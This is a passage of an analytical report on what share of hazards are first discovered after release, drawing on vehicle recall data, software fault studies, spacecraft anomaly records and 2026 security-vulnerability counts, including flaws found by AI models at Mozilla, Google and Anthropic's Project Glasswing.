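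*The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, 2022) describes a larger data set of 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers from 2009 to 2018, coded with the date and a description of each event that led to the recall decision. A senior NHTSA official said the agency itself did not have this information in a form it could analyse. A researcher could classify each recall by the event that first revealed the hazard, then calculate the share that began with field reports.

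| First event in the chronology | Who found the hazard |
|---|---|
| Crash, complaint, warranty claim or dealer's report | Users |
| Failure in the manufacturer's own test | The manufacturer |
| Factory inspection or a supplier's report of a bad batch | The manufacturer or supplier, unless a failure in use prompted the check |
| NHTSA's test of a new vehicle | The regulator |
| Another company's recall of the same part | Whoever found it at the other company |

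The coder should classify each recall by how the hazard was first recognised, not by the event that convinced the company. If an owner reports a fire and engineers then reproduce it in a laboratory, the hazard was still discovered in the field. It is harder to classify a case in which an inspector finds a weak weld, searches the warranty records and discovers that three customers had already complained of a rattle. The complaints came first, but nobody had recognised them as signs of a hazard, so it makes more sense to credit the inspector.

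An air bag recall ordered in 2026 began with field reports. In 2023 NHTSA started receiving reports of drivers killed or badly injured by exploding air bag inflators in crashes they should have survived, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. The inflators came from the Chinese company Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology, or DTN. Investigators linked later deaths to the same parts. On 16 February 2026, for example, metal fragments from an inflator made in June 2022 killed a driver in Clarksdale, Mississippi. In April NHTSA made an initial decision that the inflators were defective, and it ordered the recall on 29 April.

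All the ruptures known to NHTSA (2026) involved aftermarket air bag inflators in Chevrolet Malibus and Hyundai Sonatas. The carmakers' crash tests could not have revealed the hazard, because the cars did not contain these inflators when new. Takata air bags had already caused this kind of harm, so it was not novel by the criterion applied to drugs.

Hyundai's recall of power-folding rear seats in March 2026 also involved a hazard that its designers must have foreseen before release, because the seats were designed to stop or reverse when they met a person or an object. However, they could fail to detect one. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the fault was linked to the death of a child in Ohio on 7 March. By 23 March Hyundai had stopped selling the affected versions and was preparing a temporary software update. Without the full chronology, it is unclear whether the death was the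 company's first sign that the safeguard could fail.

### What went wrong with cars recalled in Japan

The ministry recorded 337 recalls covering 7.6 million vehicles in fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025. Some recalls involved several parts of a vehicle, so the ministry's breakdown of causes has 347 entries.

| Cause | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design: evaluation criteria too lenient | 98 | 28.2% |
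| Design: program errors | 50 | 14.4% |
| Design: other | 45 | 13.0% |
| Manufacture: unsuitable process | 84 | 24.2% |
| Manufacture: other | 64 | 18.4% |
| Unclassified or still under investigation | 6 | 1.7% |

Design faults account for 55.6% of the recall entries and manufacturing faults for 42.7%. Tests of a prototype cannot reveal a mistake that a factory makes later, as with over-tightened bolts on aircraft. The manufacturing entries are therefore not evidence of how well carmakers test their designs.

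The largest design category suggests that engineers often examined the right part but set too low a standard for it. Boeing made a similar mistake when it relied on a nail test of a cool, ungrounded battery. Only 30 entries, or 9%, fall into the ministry's separate categories for cases where the company did too little testing, assumed too mild conditions of use or misjudged the quality of its parts. However, officials choose the category after the defect is known, when it is easy to say that the criteria for a failed part were too lenient.

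Program errors rose from 34 entries to 50 in a year. They accounted for 21% of entries for imported vehicles and 8% for Japanese ones. The ministry's figures do not show whether imported vehicles contain more software or whether their makers test it less well.

### How soon the first report arrives

On average, companies first heard of a problem 28.6 months after production began, but the time varied widely. The first report arrived within six months in 24% of cases, within a year in 39% and within two years in 63%. Because these times are measured from the start of production rather than from sale, customers had the vehicles for less time than the figures suggest.

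A company that sells far more cars than it tests should expect early reports, because a fault too rare to appear in 100 test cars can still affect many of the first 100,000 customers. But the timing does not prove that customers found the faults. The ministry uses the date on which a company first received any information about the malfunction, and that information could have come from the company's own staff. The dates are even harder to interpret for imported cars, because an importer may hear of a defect only after the foreign manufacturer has investigated it, and the cars may have been on sale elsewhere before they reached Japan. This could help explain why the average was 31.1 months for imports and 26.2 months for Japanese vehicles.

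Some defects take much longer to appear because parts wear out. Jones and colleagues report that 31% of the vehicles recalled in the US since 1996 were at least four years old at the time, and 19% were at least six. In the older British data, about half of recalls came a year or more after the vehicles were built, and 80% came within three years. Recent models will therefore look safer than they are, as recently approved drugs do.

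### Recalls with no reported malfunction

Each Japanese recall notice gives the number of malfunctions, which is a clue to who found the defect. If there were none, the company probably discovered the problem itself. 100 consecutive recalls in the ministry report's list of manufacturing faults give an idea of how common this is, though they are not a random sample and leave out nearly all design faults.

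In 64 of the 100 recalls, nobody had reported a malfunction. Only 3 involved an accident. Some of the 64 look like mistakes a factory would catch in its own checks. One company filled two vehicles with the wrong refrigerant, which could catch fire if it leaked in a crash. Another swapped the left and right rear seat belts in 101 vehicles, so a sensor inside the belts might not work. Few owners would notice either fault in normal driving.

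Counting vehicles instead of recalls gives a very different result. The 64 recalls without a malfunction covered only about 2% of the vehicles in the 100 cases, and 56 of them covered fewer than 1,000 vehicles each. Of the eight recalls that covered at least 10,000 vehicles each, seven had malfunctions. The largest covered 1.7 million vehicles whose front seat bolts could work loose, and 449 of those vehicles, or about 1 in 3,800, had a reported problem.

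A second case shows how rare a dangerous fault can be. In nearly 600,000 vehicles, oil could leak from the gearbox, and at worst the leak could lock the rear wheel and make the rider fall. The company knew of 61 malfunctions, or about 1 in 9,800 vehicles, and 2 accidents. Even if the fault had been present from the first vehicle built, a test of 100 vehicles would have had only about a 1% chance of including one that failed.

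A count of zero malfunctions is only a rough sign that the company found the problem itself. A small recall can show none by chance. If a fault affects 1 vehicle in 100, a recall of ten vehicles has a 90% chance of showing no malfunction, whoever found the problem. The warning may also have come from a failure in another country, or in a different model that uses the same part. A small recall can begin outside the factory too. One covered a single vehicle that had a poorly tightened wheel nut and had already been in an accident.

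A count of malfunctions above zero is also ambiguous, because a company that finds a defect in its own tests will usually search its repair records for related failures and include any it finds in the notice. The 36 recalls with malfunctions are therefore not all field discoveries. They do show that in most of the large recalls the hazard had reached customers before the company acted, even if an engineer was the first to understand it.

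### Driverless taxis

NHTSA lists recalls of automated driving systems separately. Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox made all of those recalls from 2022 through 2025. Systems that assist a human driver are much more common, but in Japan they led to only 10 recalls in fiscal 2024, 4 of which concerned advanced headlights.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they had driven past stopped school buses, according to a Reuters report cited in Perforce's *自動車ソフトウェア開発の現状調査レポート 2026* (2026). Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, so a developer could easily have planned tests for this known hazard. But a test with one bus on an empty road might not reveal how the software behaves when another car hides the bus's stop sign, or when the bus begins to signal just as the taxi reaches it.

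Unlike a loose bolt, a software fault like this is present in every vehicle running the same version of the program, so the number of vehicles recalled reflects the size of the fleet, not how often the fault causes trouble. A better measure of exposure would be the number of times the taxis encountered a stopped school bus. A fleet can drive millions of kilometres and encounter few stopped school buses, especially if it operates mostly at night or during school holidays.

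Robotaxis also make it harder to separate field reports from a manufacturer's own findings. They have no driver to complain, and a passenger looking at a phone may not notice that the car has illegally passed a school bus. But the company can record what its vehicles do and have engineers review the recordings. If an engineer spots the violation in a recording of a paid trip, the recall chronology may describe the discovery as internal. It should still count as a field discovery, because the evidence came from use after release and the children at the bus stop had already faced the risk.

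## Software: failures that only appear in operation

Software records are sometimes detailed enough to calculate the share of faults first found in use. On one large NASA mission, 3% of the recorded software problems were found in orbit, and the share was probably higher for safety-critical ones. Jones gave an average of 85% for the share of faults found before release in US software, which implies that about 15% of faults of every kind are found in use. Researchers who have studied the faults that testing missed disagree about whether better tests would have caught them, largely because they asked different questions.

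### Defect removal efficiency

Jones calls his metric defect removal efficiency and calculates it 90 days after release. If developers find 90 faults before release and customers report another 10 in those 90 days, the efficiency is 90%. The other 10% is the field-discovery share if customers found all the faults discovered after release.

The choice of date can change the result a great deal. Suppose developers find 900 faults before release and customers keep reporting new ones for two years.

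| Time since release | Faults reported by customers | Defect removal efficiency | Field-discovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50 | 95% | 5% |
| 90 days | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| Two years | 300 | 75% | 25% |

Jones notes that one software benchmarking group stops counting faults after 30 days, so its figures are higher than his. Even 90 days is too short to reveal most of the very rare faults that Adams found in IBM's products. Krishnan points out that the metric also ignores how many customers a product has. A program with ten users can score better than one with ten million simply because fewer people could run into its faults.

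Jones's averages cover more than 13,000 projects, but they come from his own consultancy and he describes them as approximate. The average efficiency is 95% for coding mistakes, 85% for design mistakes and 77% for mistakes in the requirements, which set out what the program should do. This order makes sense because a test based on a wrong requirement passes when the program does the wrong thing.

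He estimates that most forms of testing find fewer than half of the faults present. Several weak tests can still find most of the faults between them. If each of four tests finds 40% of the remaining faults, 0.6⁴, or 13%, are left. If engineers first find 85% of the faults by reading through the design and code, only about 2% remain after the same four tests. This arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes that the fourth test works as well as the first, and faults that have survived three tests are likely to be harder to find.

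In Jones's worked examples, about 18% of the faults that reach customers are high-severity. He gives no matching figure for the faults that developers remove before release, so his examples don't show what share of serious faults they catch.

### A field-discovery share from a NASA mission

*Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, 2016) examines about 2,500 problem reports from ten years of work on a large, safety-critical NASA mission with millions of lines of software. Engineers found almost half of the problems by analysis and 38% by testing. Only 3%, or about 75, were found in orbit.

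Fewer than 9% of all the problems were safety-critical, but the proportion was higher among those found in orbit. The share of safety-critical problems that were found in orbit should therefore be above 3%. If 18% of the problems found in orbit were safety-critical, for example, that share would be about 6%. The proportion may be higher in orbit partly because engineers documented those problems more carefully and left few of them without a severity grade.

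The 3% may not apply to consumer software. Faults have far fewer chances to appear in a single mission than in a program with millions of users, and few companies can afford as much analysis as NASA.

Parts of the mission's software that had more problems before launch also tended to have more in orbit. In the system described earlier, by contrast, the parts with the most faults in testing had hardly any in operation. Finding many faults in a program before release can therefore mean either that testers have removed most of them or that many more remain.

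### Why faults escape

Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, examined 119 bug reports from users of OpenOffice, the web publishing system Nuxeo and three add-ons for the programming tool Eclipse. They judged that 83 of the faults (70%) would have been very hard to find before release, and blamed poor testing for the other 36.

The most common obstacle to finding these faults in testing was the number of possible combinations. One fault in OpenOffice made text in brackets disappear, but only when a user changed a paragraph in the Verdana font to bold italics. Some faults depended on conditions that nobody had documented, such as a folder name ending in a space. Only two were impossible for testers to reproduce, because they involved software that came out later.

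Of the 83 hard-to-find faults, 78% involved something in the user's setup, such as a particular file or operating system, and 53% caused failures that a user without special knowledge of the program might not notice. Faults like these can stay hidden long after release.

The 70% is a share only of the faults that escaped testing, and it comes from office and programming tools rather than safety-critical systems.

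Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) were more hopeful about tests in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They randomly sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported in five distributed systems, which store or process data on many computers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the program had detected an error that need not have been serious but handled it wrongly.

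| Fault behind the catastrophic failure | Share of the 48 cases |
|---|---|
| Trivial mistake in the error-handling code, such as leaving it empty | 35% |
| Other error-handling code that would fail whenever it ran | 23% |
| Complex mistake in handling an error | 34% |
| Fault outside the error-handling code | 8% |

Simple tests or a careful reading of the code could have caught the faults in the first two rows, which make up 58% of the cases. In one case, a developer had written a "TODO" note instead of code to handle the restart of a central component. When the component restarted, jobs hung across a cluster of 4,000 computers, and an operator had to log in to every machine to stop them.

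Most of the failures were also easy to recreate. The researchers concluded that a unit test, which checks one small part of a program, could reproduce 77% of the 198 failures. Almost all of the 198 would occur on three computers or fewer.

### Easy to reproduce but unlikely to be found

The two studies are compatible because they asked different questions. Gazzola and colleagues asked whether testers could reasonably have been expected to find a fault, while Yuan and colleagues mostly asked whether a test could expose it once somebody knew where to look. Many of the faults in the first study also look simple in retrospect. Among the failures whose bug reports gave enough detail, about three quarters took three user actions or fewer to trigger once the program was in a vulnerable state.

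Suppose a program offers 100 actions and crashes after one particular sequence of three. There are a million possible sequences (100 × 100 × 100), so a tester who tries 10,000 different ones at random has a 1% chance of finding the crash. A million users will soon try far more sequences than the tester did, even if none of them is looking for flaws. Once a user reports the sequence, a developer can reproduce the crash in one attempt.

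Most of the failures in the distributed systems needed at least two events, such as a network error followed by a restart, and the order of events usually mattered. Developers of these systems already ran automated code checks and injected errors to test how the programs handled them. Yuan and colleagues doubted that more testing of this kind would find the remaining faults, because testers would first have to get the system into a rare state.

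They recommended working backwards from the error-handling code and designing a test to trigger each piece of it. One system had 2,652 such pieces, a manageable number compared with all the possible sequences of events. The researchers also wrote a simple tool that searches for three obvious mistakes in error-handling code. In nine systems it found 121 new bugs and 379 questionable practices, with 115 false alarms. They estimated that it could have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems it could analyse.

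Studying past failures helped the researchers find new faults without guessing which events would trigger them. The method depends on programmers marking the places where their code handles errors. An AI model's learned parameters have no such markings, so its developers cannot make a similar list of where the model handles errors.

### Critical problems on spacecraft

Spacecraft records cover more serious problems. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski examined 199 critical anomalies reported after launch on seven spacecraft. Not all of these were problems discovered in use. An anomaly was any behaviour the operators did not expect, so a few turned out to be misunderstandings. Another 29% came up during system tests, which continue after launch because engineers keep updating the software.

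About a third of the anomalies arose in unusual situations, such as a hardware failure or recovery from an earlier fault. Only 18% occurred during critical phases such as launch or landing. Tests concentrated on those phases would have left out the periods when most of the anomalies occurred.

Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* examines how engineers responded to 189 critical anomalies. The engineers changed the flight software in 44 cases, and in 11 of these they added a requirement that had been missing. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events, such as unexpected debris interfering with a spacecraft's ability to work out its position. The other four compensated for hardware that had failed or had unexpected side effects. Lutz and Mikulski recommended more thorough hazard analysis, but found it difficult to see how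 changes to the development process could have prevented these late additions.

Missing instructions are also common in ordinary business software. *An industrial study on the differences between pre-release and post-release bugs* covers 37 projects at a bank, where fixing about 82% of the bugs found after release involved adding code. This is only weak evidence that the developers had overlooked something, because a programmer may also add lines to correct a calculation.

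One of the seven spacecraft, the Jupiter probe Galileo, allows a rough estimate of the share of critical problems first found in operation. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of an earlier paper by Lutz, reports 122 safety-related errors that engineers found in Galileo's software during integration and system testing. After launch, the number of critical anomalies per spacecraft ranged from 8 to 61. If Galileo's number was in that range, its share was between 6% (8 out of 130) and 33% (61 out of 183). The two counts are not fully comparable because the post-launch count includes problems with operating procedures, while the testing count leaves out errors that engineers found before integration.

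### Judging whether a test could have found a fault

The test that would have caught a failure tends to look obvious once people know how the failure happened. Prokop tried to allow for this in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, which reviews 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. Prokop judged that extra code could have prevented 40% of the incidents, and that only 16% were "unknown unknowns", which nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort. Prokop acknowledges that this category is highly subjective and that, with unlimited resources, engineers could arguably have foreseen every incident.

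One of Prokop's examples is a software error that affected F-22 fighter jets in 2007, when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment. Prokop questions whether anyone would have mentioned the date line in the requirements in advance, and suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the error.

The two studies set different thresholds, so the 16% does not necessarily conflict with the 70% of faults that Gazzola and colleagues considered very hard to find. Gazzola and colleagues counted a fault as hard to find if it was hidden among too many combinations, even if testers could easily have checked the right one. Neither figure measures the percentage of escaped faults that a better test programme would have caught.

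Researchers could find out more fairly by giving engineers only the documents that existed before release and the original test budget. The engineers would write a test plan without knowing what later went wrong, and the researchers would then check whether the plan included the conditions that caused the failure. Yuan and colleagues avoided hindsight in another way when they searched for faulty error handling, because their tool flagged code that was not yet known to have caused a failure. They reported 171 of the suspected problems to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143.

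### Recent failures in cloud services

Cloud providers, which run software for customers over the internet, have published many reports of serious failures. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 of them from five large systems, including Google Cloud, GitHub and Microsoft's Azure. The causes include software bugs, wrong settings, overloaded resources and failures that spread from one service to another.

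Incident records are often incomplete. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that Amazon's cloud business specified a cause for only 2.1% of its recorded events. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) uses Microsoft's much more detailed internal database. The study covers only severe incidents with detailed explanations, so it probably underrepresents failures that engineers never explained.

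To calculate a field-discovery share from these reports, a provider would have to add the serious faults that its engineers caught before each change went live. It would also have to decide what counts as a release, because a configuration change can cause a failure without any new software. Yuan and colleagues found that configuration changes contributed to 23% of the failures they studied, and most of those changes were valid. In 2011, a configuration change at Amazon mistakenly sent traffic to a network that could not carry it. Machines that lost contact with one another kept searching for replacements, which created more traffic, and the outage took down more than 70 websites. Even a complete test of the software before installation could have missed these conditions. It therefore makes sense for a cloud service to count each significant configuration change as a new release.

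## Security flaws: how many are found by outsiders and attackers

In 2025 Google counted 90 software flaws that attackers used before a fix was available, about 0.2% of all flaws published that year. Outside researchers find a much larger share. In a 2013 study, their paid reports accounted for 28% of the flaws fixed in Google's Chrome browser, and outsiders reported 10% of those fixed in the Firefox browser in April 2026. None of these figures measures the share of flaws first found after release, because they leave out flaws that vendors caught before release. The figures are also changing quickly, because in 2026 AI systems began finding large numbers of flaws that had survived years of testing.

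### When someone is looking for the hazard

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for example to read private data or take control of a computer. Users run into ordinary faults by chance, so a fault that needs very unusual conditions seldom does much harm, but attackers create those conditions on purpose. If a program mishandles one file in a trillion and its users open a billion files a year, they will encounter the fault about once in 1,000 years. An attacker who knows about the fault can make such a file and send it to thousands of people in a day.

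The rule of three is therefore little help with security. A developer could test a program on a trillion ordinary files without learning how long a skilled person would need to find the dangerous one. The chance of discovery depends on how hard people search as well as how much they use the program.

After a product's release, the vendor's own staff, outside researchers and attackers may all look for vulnerabilities in it. Many vendors pay bug bounties to outsiders who report a vulnerability privately. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the vendor has released a fix.

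When an attack on a real user reveals a new flaw, that is clearly a field discovery. Outside researchers usually find flaws by studying their own copy of a program before anyone has been hurt, as when they look for ways around an AI model's safeguards. The vendor's tests still missed these flaws, so it makes sense to count them separately.

### What outside researchers find

In 2013 Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner examined three years of bounties paid for security flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Mozilla had paid 190 bounties for Firefox, totaling about $570,000. Google had paid 501 for Chrome, totaling about $580,000, and these reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in its security announcements. Outsiders' share of the announced Chrome flaws was at least that high, because some outsiders may have reported flaws without receiving a bounty.

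Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives a more recent breakdown of the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview is an AI model made by Anthropic.

| Who found the flaw | Fixed in April 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, using Mythos Preview, for Firefox version 150 | 271 | 64% |
| Mozilla, by other means or for other versions | 111 | 26% |
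| Outside reporters | 41 | 10% |

About two thirds of the 111 also came from AI models, so AI found roughly 345 of the 423 flaws, or 82%.

The outside share was low because Mozilla had started finding so many more flaws itself, not because outsiders had become less useful. Their 41 reports in one month were a lot, given that Mozilla fixed only 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, whoever had found them.

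The same thing seems to have happened at Chrome. Its announcements in late March and early April 2026 credited Google with a handful of flaws each, but the one on 5 May credited it with 100, according to SecurityWeek's *Google's Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI*. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that by March the company had also received more bug reports from outsiders than in the whole of 2025. Google then changed its bounty rules to favour flaws that its own tools were not finding, which could change the outside share again even if Chrome's quality stays the same.

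### Why credits can mislead

Published credits can greatly exaggerate the share of flaws that outsiders find. Most public counts of vulnerabilities use CVE numbers, which are entries in an international catalogue. Mozilla gives outside reports their own entries but groups its own finds under shared entries. Three entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 flaws found internally, which a count of entries would record as 3 discoveries.

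If each of April's 41 outside reports had its own entry and the 382 internal finds shared five entries, outsiders would appear to have found 41 of 46 flaws (89%), when they had actually found 41 of 423 (10%).

Mozilla says some browsers create no entries for flaws their own staff discover. Google's current policy is to publish every security bug that reaches Chrome's main version, whoever found it. Its notes for Chrome 152 list 327 security fixes and credit flaws either to Google or to an outside reporter. Records like this make it possible to calculate fairly what share of flaws outsiders found, but only for flaws that reached users.

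Neither browser's figures include flaws caught before release. In May 2026 Google's AI tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities in new code from reaching Chrome's users. Dividing this number by the hundreds of flaws Google fixed in released versions around the same time would be misleading, because many of those had built up over years. A fair comparison would require tracking all the flaws that programmers introduced in a given month and recording where each was eventually found.

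### How many flaws attackers use first

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's yearly count of zero-days. The Estonian cybersecurity authority, RIA, gives the number of published vulnerabilities for the same years in *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*.

| Year | Zero-days exploited | Vulnerabilities published | Zero-days as a share |
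|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 28,816 | 0.35% |
| 2024 | 78 | 39,967 | 0.20% |
| 2025 | 90 | 48,176 | 0.19% |

The share almost halved between 2023 and 2025, mainly because people published more flaws. Attackers used nearly as many zero-days as before.

Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, argues that at least 4,000 of the entries published in 2025 do not represent distinct vulnerabilities. Removing them makes little difference to the zero-days' share, which is still 0.2%. Counting only serious flaws could raise the share more. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data set from the research group Epoch AI, includes about 19,600 flaws from 2025 rated high or critical in severity. Even if all 90 zero-days were among them, they would make up less than 0.5% of the group.

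The number of zero-days is less certain. Charrier and colleagues count a flaw if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available. The vendor may already have known about the flaw and been working on a patch, so attackers did not necessarily discover all 90. On the other hand, Google can only count attacks that somebody detected. It found 14 zero-days in equipment at the edge of networks, such as routers, but thinks the true number is probably higher because most of these devices cannot run the usual detection software.

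Browser makers publish some of the best records of who finds flaws, but browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025. Nearly half were in products for businesses. The share of flaws that outsiders find in Chrome and Firefox may therefore be a poor guide to the share they find in the software that attackers target most.

Attackers can also exploit flaws that somebody else found first, because many users are slow to install fixes. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that about 1.4% of published flaws are known to have been used in attacks. That is about seven times the zero-day share. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different companies with different methods, but it suggests that most of the flaws attackers use were not zero-days.

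### How long flaws stay hidden

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured how long security flaws remained in the code of 11 open-source projects before someone fixed them. The average was four years, with project averages ranging from about two years for Chromium, the project behind Chrome, to about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*.

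If a browser releases a new version every four weeks, a flaw that lasts two years would go undetected through about 26 rounds of release testing.

Long lifetimes also make early counts of escaped flaws, such as Jones's count at 90 days, far too low. If people discovered flaws at a steady rate and the average flaw lasted four years, they would find only about 6% of them in the first 90 days.

The true average is probably longer than four years, because researchers can only measure the lifetimes of flaws that somebody has found. Alexopoulos and colleagues also report that the average age of the flaws fixed each year was rising, partly because the code was getting older.

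Some flaws are known to a few people long before the vendor hears of them. Ablon and Bogart analysed more than 200 such flaws for the research organisation RAND in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). On average, 6.9 years passed between the first private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero Day Software Vulnerabilities Lifespan Almost Seven Years*. The flaws had existed for longer than that, because the period was measured from their discovery.

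Two groups rarely found the same flaw, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. This matters to a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret for its own use. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose them.

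Rare rediscovery can also mean that a program has many more flaws than have been found. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program and a second team, working separately, finds 50, with only 5 on both lists. The second team found 5% of the first team's flaws, so it may have found about 5% of all the flaws. In that case the program has around 1,000 flaws (50 ÷ 0.05), and the two teams together have missed about 855.

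This calculation can estimate the total number of flaws, but it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the easy flaws, because their lists will overlap more, and too high if the teams look at different parts of the program.

### Old flaws that AI found in 2026

The number of vulnerabilities published each month rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,223 in November, according to Epoch AI. By 5 December the total for the year was 109,348, more than twice the total for 2025. Flaws rated high or critical rose almost as fast, from 2,035 to 7,995, so the increase was not limited to minor flaws. KIberblick reported that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI search accounted for most of what the company was seeing.

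In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Later counts range from hundreds to more than 100,000, depending on what they include.

| What the figure counts | Date (2026) | Number |
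|---|---|---|
| Flaws verified through Glasswing | October | At least 129,000 |
| Possible flaws on Anthropic's public dashboard | 2 November | 37,966 |
| Of these, checked by outside reviewers | 2 November | 6,376 |
| Of these, confirmed as valid | 2 November | 6,009 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 2 November | 217 |
| CVE entries that credit Anthropic | 9 November | 442 |

The largest figure comes from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), and the dashboard figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outsiders can check only part of the programme because, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix.

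VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much less favorable assessment. It counted the 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two of the flaws. Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

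These are good reasons not to treat every AI report as a vulnerability. The small number of fixes is weaker evidence against the findings, because it also depends on how much time maintainers have. Anthropic said in May that the main limit on progress was now how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. The number of attacks is also a poor test of whether a flaw was real, since attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws.

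The browser makers' own figures are more convincing, because their engineers had to fix the code. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. One flaw its AI tools found had been in the code for more than 13 years. Mozilla's examples include flaws 15 and 20 years old, but it chose them to illustrate the work, so they may not be typical.

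Of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. But Firefox has several layers of protection, and an attacker usually needs flaws in more than one of them to take over the browser.

Attackers have AI too, and in May 2026 Google identified the first zero-day attack that it believed criminals had developed with AI, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. But Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports that in September Google attributed the rise in attacks during the first eight months of the year mainly to faster use of high-risk flaws rather than a surge in new zero-days. So far, AI seems to have increased the number of flaws that defenders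 find first much more than the number that attackers find first.

### Better tests or cheaper search?

Tests before release could probably have found many of these flaws. They were in the code all along, and finding them didn't require unusual use or worn parts. Mozilla's system confirms a suspected flaw by building a test that triggers it. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said Mozilla had not seen any bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, SecurityWeek reported. Google now runs AI tools on changes to Chrome's code every day, which is how it caught the vulnerabilities it blocked in May.

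Even so, the developers may not have been able to find these flaws at the time. If an expert needed two weeks to find each of the 271 flaws, finding them all would have taken that expert more than ten years, even with no time spent on code without flaws. Few companies could have delayed a release that long or hired enough experts to avoid the delay.

Developers' automated tools missed some of the flaws. The most common method is fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and detects any crashes. One of Mozilla's examples was in code that both its own staff and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively. Alexopoulos and colleagues likewise found that introducing fuzzing had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory-handling flaws.

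Search has also become more effective, as well as cheaper. Mozilla had tried earlier AI models, including GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Newer models in the same system were better at finding possible flaws and building tests to prove them. Fuzzing still has advantages, and Google considers it especially good at finding bugs that involve distant parts of the code.

The most reasonable conclusion is that testing could have found many of the flaws in principle, but no affordable test could have done so when the programs were first released. The older records are therefore a doubtful guide to future software. A vendor that uses the new tools before each release should leave fewer flaws for others to find. But the tools will also reveal more of the flaws that remain, so the number found after release could keep rising for some time even as new code gets safer.

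Researchers could measure the improvement by running a current AI system on an old version of a program and recording how many of the later-discovered flaws it finds, how many false alarms it raises and what the search costs. They would have to keep the answers from the system. Google's system, for example, can consult a record of every published Chrome vulnerability and the full history of the code. A fair trial would remove that information and use only flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

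Vendors can also protect users from flaws that nobody has found. Outside researchers had reported several ways to escape one of Firefox's protective barriers, all by the same general route. Mozilla changed the design to close that route instead of fixing each flaw separately. Its records later showed that AI models had tried the route many times and failed. The change serves the same purpose as the steel enclosure around the 787's battery.

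## Separating hazards that were missed from hazards that were concealed

A hazard that becomes public through an accident may have appeared in tests years earlier. Someone may have seen it and either believed it was fixed or kept quiet. Counting such a case as a miss understates how well tests find hazards. It also suggests the wrong remedy, because a company that hides one bad result can hide the next. Few of the counts in earlier sections separate these cases from real misses.

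### Four explanations for a late hazard

A coder can sort late hazards by what people knew on the day of release.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked for | The test plans contain no check for this harm | Fenfluramine: doctors had no reason to scan patients' heart valves |
| Looked for but not seen | Engineers tested for the harm and got a clean result | Boeing 787 battery: the other cells survived the 2006 nail test |
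| Seen but misjudged | A test showed the harm, and the people responsible thought it was minor or fixed | DC-10 cargo door |
| Seen and withheld | A test showed the harm, and the company hid the result from customers or regulators | Takata air bag inflators |

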